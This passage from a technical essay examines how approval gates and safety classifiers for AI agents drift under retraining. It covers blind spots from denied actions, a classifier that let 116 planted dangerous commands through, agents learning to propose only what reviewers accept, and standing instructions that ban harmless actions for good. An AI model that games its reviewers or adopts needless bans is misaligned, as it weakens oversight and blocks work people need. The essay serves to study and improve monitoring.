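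In the follow-up, only 48.6% of the rejections had a matching price record, and the share ranged from 33% to 72% depending on which filter had rejected the token. A correction in October 2026 attributed the missing records to the tracker, which started almost a day late and stopped following a rejection when the program rejected the same token again. Agents also repeat requests, so a system that logs denials should track each one separately.

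Waiting works when the relevant facts develop in the same way whether or not the action runs. After a denied deletion, for example, the developer can check whether anyone opens the files over the next month. If somebody does, the deletion would probably have caused trouble. Security researchers may also later report that a denied package was malicious. Waiting doesn't help with a denied email or public post, because the harm would have come from people's reactions to it. It also doesn't help with most changes to a live system's settings.

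### Correcting a substitute with real outcomes

Approved actions have real outcomes, and a developer can replay those actions too. The comparison shows how often the replay is wrong.

Suppose a reviewer approved 500 deletions, 29 of them harmful, and a replay flags 17 of the harmful ones and 47 of the 471 harmless ones. The replay flags 12.8% of the approved deletions, although only 5.8% did harm, so it overstates the harm rate by 7 percentage points. It also flags 138 of the 500 denied deletions, or 27.6%.

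One way to correct that figure is to subtract the average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which belongs to a method called prediction-powered inference:

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷ − Y)

Here p̂ is the share flagged, and the sum is over the m cases where the developer knows both the replay's verdict Ŷ and the real outcome Y. The estimate for the denied deletions is 27.6% − 7.0% = 20.6%, which is further from the true rate of 36.2% than the uncorrected figure. The replay's errors on approved deletions are mostly false alarms, because most of those deletions are harmless, but among the denied deletions missed harms outnumber false alarms.

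Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, keep the two kinds of error separate, as in the earlier calculation with the scanner. If s is the share of harmful deletions flagged and f the share of harmless ones, then

θ̂ = (p̂ − f) / (s − f) = (0.276 − 0.100) / (0.586 − 0.100) ≈ 36.2%

This works even though the denied group contains a larger share of harmful deletions. Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval would be wide, from about 23% to 55%, mainly because only 29 approved deletions did harm. It is still precise enough for a decision because the whole interval is above the earlier cut-off of 12.4%.

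But the formula assumes that s and f are the same for denied deletions as for approved ones. Suppose the 17 harmful deletions that the replay flagged included all 9 in scratch data but only 8 of the 20 in shared data, because a snapshot can't show what colleagues need. Of the 181 harmful deletions that the reviewer denied, 180 were in shared data. The replay would then flag only 73 of the 181, plus 32 harmless deletions, for a total of 21% of all denied deletions. Its results on the approved deletions would be the same as before.

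| Estimated harm rate among denied deletions | Replay equally good on both targets | Replay worse on shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, uncorrected | 27.6% | 21.0% |
| After subtracting the average error on approved deletions | 20.6% | 14.0% |
| After correcting with s and f from approved deletions | 36.2% | 22.7% |
| Truth | 36.2% | 36.2% |

The error can also be an overestimate, because reviewers tend to deny the most obvious dangers. In Anthropic's planted test, the classifier caught 96% of the dangerous commands that testers had blocked, but 88% of those they had approved. A developer who assumed a rate of 88% for both groups would overestimate the danger among denied commands.

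A few real outcomes from denied actions would solve this. If random approval let 50 of the denied deletions run, the developer could subtract the replay's average error on those 50 from the replay's estimate. The corrected estimate would be right on average in both columns of the table. The replay in the first column would only reduce the standard error to 6.4 points, from 6.8 with the 50 outcomes alone. A replay that flagged 95% of harmful deletions and 2% of harmless ones would reduce it to about 2.5 points.

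As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that the squared correlation between a model judge's scores and human labels should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The replay in the first column has a squared correlation of 0.27 with real outcomes.

The developer has no approved installs to compare with a replay of installs, but could test the replay on packages already known to be malicious or safe. The developer would then have to assume that the replay works equally well on packages from the unfamiliar source.

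## How repeated retraining makes reviewers' blind spots permanent

Developers keep retraining their models, and each new log depends on what the last model approved and what the agent has learned to propose. A mistake that starts with a few reviewers can outlast them because the evidence that would correct it never enters a log.

### How a safe action disappears

The installs in the invented log of 10,000 requests could disappear like this:

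1. Reviewers deny all 200 installs from the unfamiliar source, though only 2 would do harm.
2. A developer trains an automated gate on those decisions. The gate gives installs a score of 0 and denies them without asking anyone.
3. The developer trains the agent on what the gate approved. The agent learns to fix a broken package by deleting and rebuilding it instead.
4. The next log contains no installs, either approved or denied.

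The audit described earlier would mark the installs in the first log, but the last log contains no such installs to mark. Reviewers may have since learned that the source is safe, but nobody asks them about it any more.

Step 3 depends on training, because an agent that has seen its denials but not been trained on them may keep making the same requests. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) tested language models that repeatedly chose from a list of 40 possible changes to another agent. Without any history, the models put more probability on the changes the process had rejected than a uniform random choice would. Telling the models which changes had been rejected reduced repeats in every model. Repeated requests are a nuisance for reviewers, but they keep the group visible to an audit.

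### How a harmful action becomes routine

The opposite loop starts with a harmful action that reviewers approve. If nobody notices the harm, the log records a success. The harm rate in the log is then

P(recorded harm) = P(harm) × P(someone notices | harm)

In the browser game described earlier, 65% of players approved a script that sent data to an outside server. Suppose an agent proposes such a script 100 times, reviewers approve it 65 times, and someone notices the leak in 5% of the approved runs. The log then shows harm in about 3 of the 65 runs, or 5%, although all 65 did harm. That rate is below the earlier cut-off of 1/11, so a gate trained on recorded outcomes approves the script every time. If the agent proposes it another 100 times, all 100 runs go ahead, people notice about 5 leaks, and the recorded rate is still 5%.

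Retraining on more data doesn't fix this, because the error is in the labels. But this loop is easier to break than the first one, since the actions do run and leave traces. Anyone who carefully checked even a few of those 100 runs would find the leak.

### Locked out after five trials

A gate can also create its own blind spot through bad luck. Suppose a kind of action is harmful 5% of the time. The gate tries it five times, and blocks it for good if the observed harm rate is 10% or more. One harm in five trials is 20%, so a single harm is enough. The chance of a permanent wrong block is

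1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

If an agent uses ten such kinds of action, the chance that the gate wrongly blocks at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. On average it blocks between two and three of them. The blocks also look justified in the log, because the average observed harm rate among the blocked kinds is 22%, more than four times the true rate, and no further outcomes are recorded that could bring it down.

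More trials help, but the improvement is uneven. The last column shows how often the same rule would pass an action that is harmful 20% of the time.

| Trials before the decision | Blocks an action that is 5% harmful | Passes an action that is 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 26.4% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 0.2% |

Ten trials produce more wrong blocks than five because one harm in ten still meets the 10% limit. Rechecking after every trial also produces more wrong blocks. If a gate starts checking after five trials and rechecks after each new one, a single harm anywhere in the first ten trials is enough to trigger a block, so the gate will wrongly block at least 40% of these actions.

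As before, only the wrong approvals can come to light. Over many rounds, they therefore tend to get corrected, while the wrong blocks accumulate.

### Predictive policing

An early mathematical model of such a loop comes from policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes one officer and two neighbourhoods, with crime records represented by balls in an urn, red for one neighbourhood and black for the other. Each day a ball is drawn at random and put back, and its colour decides where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added.

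If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value rather than at one half. The distribution of that value depends only on the balls in the urn at the start, so no one can ever tell from the records that the neighbourhoods are alike. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second neighbourhood, with probability 1.

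Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have spent 56.7% of their time in the first of two areas, but the simulated patrols eventually spent all their time there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

Their correction discards some of the records. If officers go to one area 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the analyst drops 90% of the crimes they discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second. This has the same effect as inverse propensity weighting, and it brought the simulated patrols close to the correct rates. It also has the same weakness, because an area that nobody visits has no records to keep. The proof assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go.

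An approval gate differs from a patrol in that discovering a harm usually leads to fewer approvals, whereas discovering a crime leads to more patrols. The urn is a closer match for the agent, which learns to repeat whatever reviewers approve. Suppose an agent can do a job in two equally useful ways, and reviewers approve the first 97% of the time and the second 95%. If each round of training weights the agent's use of each method by its approval rate, as imitation does, the first method will eventually crowd out the second. Starting from equal use, the first would take about 105 rounds to reach a 90% share, but only four if the approval rates were 95% and 50%. Small differences in approval rates may therefore never matter in practice, but large ones can remove an option within a few releases.

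### Ten cycles of lending

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, studied the same problem with real loan data. They took three datasets in which every outcome is known and hid the outcomes that a lender wouldn't have seen. The simulated lender starts by training a model on a random sample of borrowers. In each cycle, new applicants arrive, the lender approves those the model predicts will repay, and it retrains the model after seeing how the approved loans turned out.

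Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, compares seven ways of treating rejected applicants: ignoring them, an ideal case in which everyone's outcome is known, and five kinds of reject inference. Among the credit card customers in Taiwan, 22.0% defaulted. After ten cycles, defaulters made up only 17.1% of the training data when the lender ignored rejected applicants. They made up 26.8% with simple extrapolation, where the model labels the people it rejects and the lender retrains on those labels.

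Simple extrapolation nevertheless had the highest accuracy of the seven methods, on every dataset and with both types of model. The ideal version had lower accuracy than ignoring the rejected applicants. Scarone attributes this to real outcomes being more varied and so harder to predict. A lender who chose by accuracy would pick the worst method and think the model was improving.

In the invented log, a model's own labels can inflate its score. Suppose a gate approves routine commands and denies every deletion and install. Measured against the true outcomes, it is correct on 9,003 of the 10,000 requests, or 90%. If the developer applies the label "harmful" to every request the gate denied and tests the gate against those labels, it counts as correct on 9,991.

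The study measures what accuracy misses with a version of "kickout" that differs from Ribeiro and Raimundo's. It is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted minus the share who would have repaid, so it runs from −1 to 1. Calculating it requires the outcomes of rejected applicants, which a real lender has only if it approves some of them anyway. Scarone and Baeza-Yates therefore had the lender approve a fraction of rejected applicants and observe whether they repaid. On the Taiwanese data, approving all rejected applicants lowered accuracy by 1.5% and raised kickout by 16%. Approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to diagnose how badly the loop had distorted the data, though not necessarily to repair it.

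Kickout would need changing before it could be used for an approval gate, because it gives wrong and right denials equal weight. 40% of deletions of shared data are harmful, so a gate that denied them all would score −0.2, even though denying them is correct when a harm is ten times as bad as a success is good.

The published accounts also differ on which metrics mislead, so no single pattern in the usual metrics identifies the loop. The abstract of *The Illusion of Improvement* reports that accuracy improves while recall collapses, but Scarone reports that simple extrapolation had the highest recall as well as the highest accuracy. Recall can mean the share of defaulters the lender catches or the share of good borrowers it accepts, which may explain the difference. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) describes an earlier simulation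 that ignored rejected applicants, in which accuracy usually fell slightly while recall rose. Wrongly rejected applicants never entered the new data, so they made up a shrinking share of the cases and the model appeared to make fewer such mistakes.

The training data also needs more than the right proportion of bad cases. A developer who labelled 183 of the 700 denied requests "harmful" at random would match the true number exactly, but most of those labels would be on the wrong requests. The data can also be useful without matching the population. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulated acceptance loop, labelling a few rejected applicants made the training data only about 4% more like the full population, but recovered more than 22% of the performance lost to the bias.

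These lenders began with a random sample of thousands of borrowers, so they had some outcomes for every common type of applicant. An agent's developer usually lacks such a sample. The invented log has no outcomes for installs, even at the start.

### How far retraining can drift

Applicants in lending simulations like these don't react to the model, but agents and many people do react to a gate. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) combined it with missing outcomes in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*.

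Let φ be the model in use and D(φ) the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using it. The expected loss of another model θ on those cases is

J(φ, θ) = E[ ℓ(X, Y, θ) ], with X and Y drawn from D(φ)

Retraining replaces the current model θₜ with whichever θ minimises J(θₜ, θ). A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the cases it produces gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining converges to a stable model when εβ/γ is below 1, where ε measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, β how much the gradient of the loss changes with the data, and γ how sharply curved the loss is. Their result assumes the developer sees every outcome.

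Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails if the developer sees only the outcomes of accepted cases. Their example has two types of applicant, x = −1 (90% of them) and x = 1 (10%), and all of them would repay a loan. The model's score is θx, where θ can be anything from 0 to B, and the lender accepts scores of at least 0. With everyone's outcomes, the best value is θ = 0, and the lender accepts everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only applicants with x = 1. Retraining on their repayments pushes θ up to B. With B = 5, the model then wrongly puts the rejected applicants' chance of repaying below 1%.

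A single round of retraining can therefore produce a model as far from the right answer as the range of possible models allows, even when nobody reacts to the model. This example is a worst case built for a proof, using a model that has only one adjustable number and can't represent "everyone repays", so it doesn't show how far models usually drift under retraining.

Their remedy is to keep the real outcomes of accepted cases and give each rejected case a range for its chance of a good outcome. The developer then trains the model against something close to the worst case within those ranges. The model stays within a certain distance of the stable one, and that limit shrinks as the ranges narrow or the lender rejects fewer people.

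To get the ranges, they assume the chance of repayment changes only gradually between similar applicants, much as Khan and colleagues do in off-policy evaluation. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the average range narrowed to about 8 percentage points. The method ended closer to the stable model than the alternatives did, including retraining on accepted cases alone. But how gradual the change is can't be estimated from accepted cases. In one version of the experiment, they estimated it from a few randomly accepted applicants, which brings back exploration.

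A model can be stable under retraining and still be bad. Once an agent has stopped proposing installs, a gate that would deny every install makes no mistakes on the requests it receives, so retraining produces the same gate. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues identify two ways that retraining can fail when it ignores the value of exploration, even if the AI and its users have aligned incentives.

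### Instructions that agents carry between sessions

A blind spot can become permanent without retraining. Many coding agents start each session by loading a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md. Another model may read transcripts of past sessions and suggest additions to this file. After a few denied installs, that model could suggest "never install from this source", and an agent that follows the instruction will never produce evidence against it.

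Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026) model this process mathematically in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*. The transcripts show whether the agent followed an instruction in the file and sometimes whether following it did harm, but they provide evidence about an instruction that isn't in the file only when its absence causes a failure that a reviewer notices.

How often an agent follows an instruction doesn't show whether the instruction is any good, so a policy of deleting the most ignored instructions can remove useful ones. The paper gives a case with two instructions, a helpful one that the agent often ignores and a worthless or harmful one that it usually follows. As sessions accumulate, the chance that this policy deletes the helpful one approaches 100%. The paper also proves that unless the transcripts show how much each followed instruction helped, any policy for editing the file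 will, in some cases, lose value in proportion to the number of sessions.

Old instructions tend to stay. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Chakrabarti of 1,867 repositories, in which instruction files more than doubled in length over their lives and deletions became rarer as the files aged. In their own analysis, under certain conditions on how harmful delays and false additions are, the best rule is to add an instruction only after reviewers have seen the same gap twice within a limited number of sessions. Banning a kind of action calls for at least as much caution, because the ban removes the evidence that could overturn it.

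### When a model replaces the reviewer

Once an automated reviewer takes over, most new log entries record its decisions. In the Codex snapshot described earlier, only 3 of the 720 reviewed actions prompted a question to the user. Claude Code's auto mode returns control to the user after repeated blocks. The remaining human decisions therefore come mostly from sessions where the classifier had already blocked many actions.

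A developer who retrains on those human decisions can learn where the classifier is too strict but not where it is too lenient, because people see some of what it blocks and nothing that it allows. In Anthropic's planted test, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. All 116 would be labeled "approved" in a log of its own decisions, and a successor trained on that log would learn to treat them as safe.

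Human labels would have been much worse in that test, because the testers approved 910 of the commands and missed more of them later in a session. Replacing people can therefore improve the labels at first. But people's mistakes vary, and the testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. A classifier that makes the same decision every time leaves no such disagreements to investigate.

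A weaker model can lose much more of what people knew. *Trace2Policy* (2026) built a decision-making agent from records of how experts worked. Across four test sets, the agent was right 74% to 80% of the time, but approving everything would have been right about 77% of the time. The agent caught only 28% to 39% of the cases it should have rejected. If a second model learned from this agent's decisions instead of the experts', more than 60% of the cases that should be rejected would appear in its training data as approvals.

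The developer should therefore keep the old human decisions and store them separately from the model's. The blind second review described earlier can add new human decisions, but its sample has to include requests that the classifier approved, because the missed dangers are among them.

### Warning signs

None of these signs proves that a loop has formed, but each is a reason to look.

| Sign | How a loop could cause it | Harmless explanation |
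|---|---|---|
| The agent stops proposing a kind of action | Training on denials removed it | The tasks or tools changed |
| The approval rate rises with each version | The agent has learned what reviewers accept | The agent makes better proposals |
| Accuracy rises on new logs but not on an old test set | The new logs contain fewer difficult cases | The test set is out of date |
| The share of harmful cases in the training data moves away from the share in a random sample | Denied cases are missing or have wrong labels | The random sample is too small |
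| The latest real outcome for a kind of action is months old | The gate no longer approves it | Few tasks need it |

A developer needs records from earlier versions to detect the first and last signs. Someone who audits only the newest log can't see that a kind of action has vanished from it.

### Countermeasures

The most direct countermeasure is to approve a small random share of denied requests in every round, subject to the limits and drawbacks described earlier. The share and the exclusions should stay the same across versions so that the results are comparable. Scarone and Baeza-Yates' 2% to 5% would give only 14 to 35 outcomes from the 700 denials in the invented log, including 4 to 10 installs. A developer would have to combine several rounds or choose a higher rate for a few kinds of action.

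Random approval can't produce outcomes for actions that the agent no longer proposes. One remedy is to give some tasks to an older version of the agent. If the older version handled 5% of the work in a log of 10,000 requests and still proposed installs 2% of the time, it would propose about 10 installs. Approving one in ten of those at random would yield about one outcome, so it is much easier to investigate a kind of action before the agent stops proposing it.

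A frozen test set is a fixed collection of requests with verified labels that nobody uses for training. Because the set doesn't change, a better score can't come from easier cases. With 100 dangerous requests in the set, a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% is about twice the standard error, so smaller changes could easily be chance. The labels need to come from real outcomes or independent experts. If the original reviewers labelled the set, they would mark every install as harmful, and a new model would lose points for judging installs correctly. The developer should also build a new set as the agent's work changes, and report the two scores separately.

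Rotating reviewers helps when only some of them share a blind spot. Suppose one colleague in ten knows the package source and would approve its installs. If one randomly chosen reviewer handles every request, there is a 90% chance that the log will contain no install outcomes. If software assigns each request at random among all ten, about 20 of the 200 installs will reach that colleague. Rotating between classifiers trained on the same old log helps much less, because they will have learned the same mistakes.

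Learned denials can also expire, after which that kind of action goes back to a person or a small trial. In the lock-out example, five new trials would reduce the chance of a wrong block from 22.6% to 5.1%, since the action would have to fail both sets. But for an action that is harmful 20% of the time, they would also raise the chance of passing from 33% to 55%. Adding new trials to the old results is safer. After one harm in five trials, an action would need six further harmless trials to bring its observed rate of harm below 10%. The chance of six harmless trials in a row is 74% for an action that is harmful 5% of the time and 26% for one that is harmful 20% of the time. Bans that come from a policy shouldn't expire this way, because nobody inferred them from the log.

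Finally, developers should track missed harms separately from accuracy. In the invented log, 221 of the 10,000 requests are harmful, so approving everything would be 97.8% accurate. The human reviewer, with 38 wrong approvals and 517 wrong denials, is 94.5% accurate but stops 183 of the 221 harmful requests. Retraining for accuracy alone would therefore favor a gate that approves everything. For each version of the gate, it is better to report how many harmful actions it approved, how many it stopped, and how many harmless ones it denied, using the random sample to estimate the last two.
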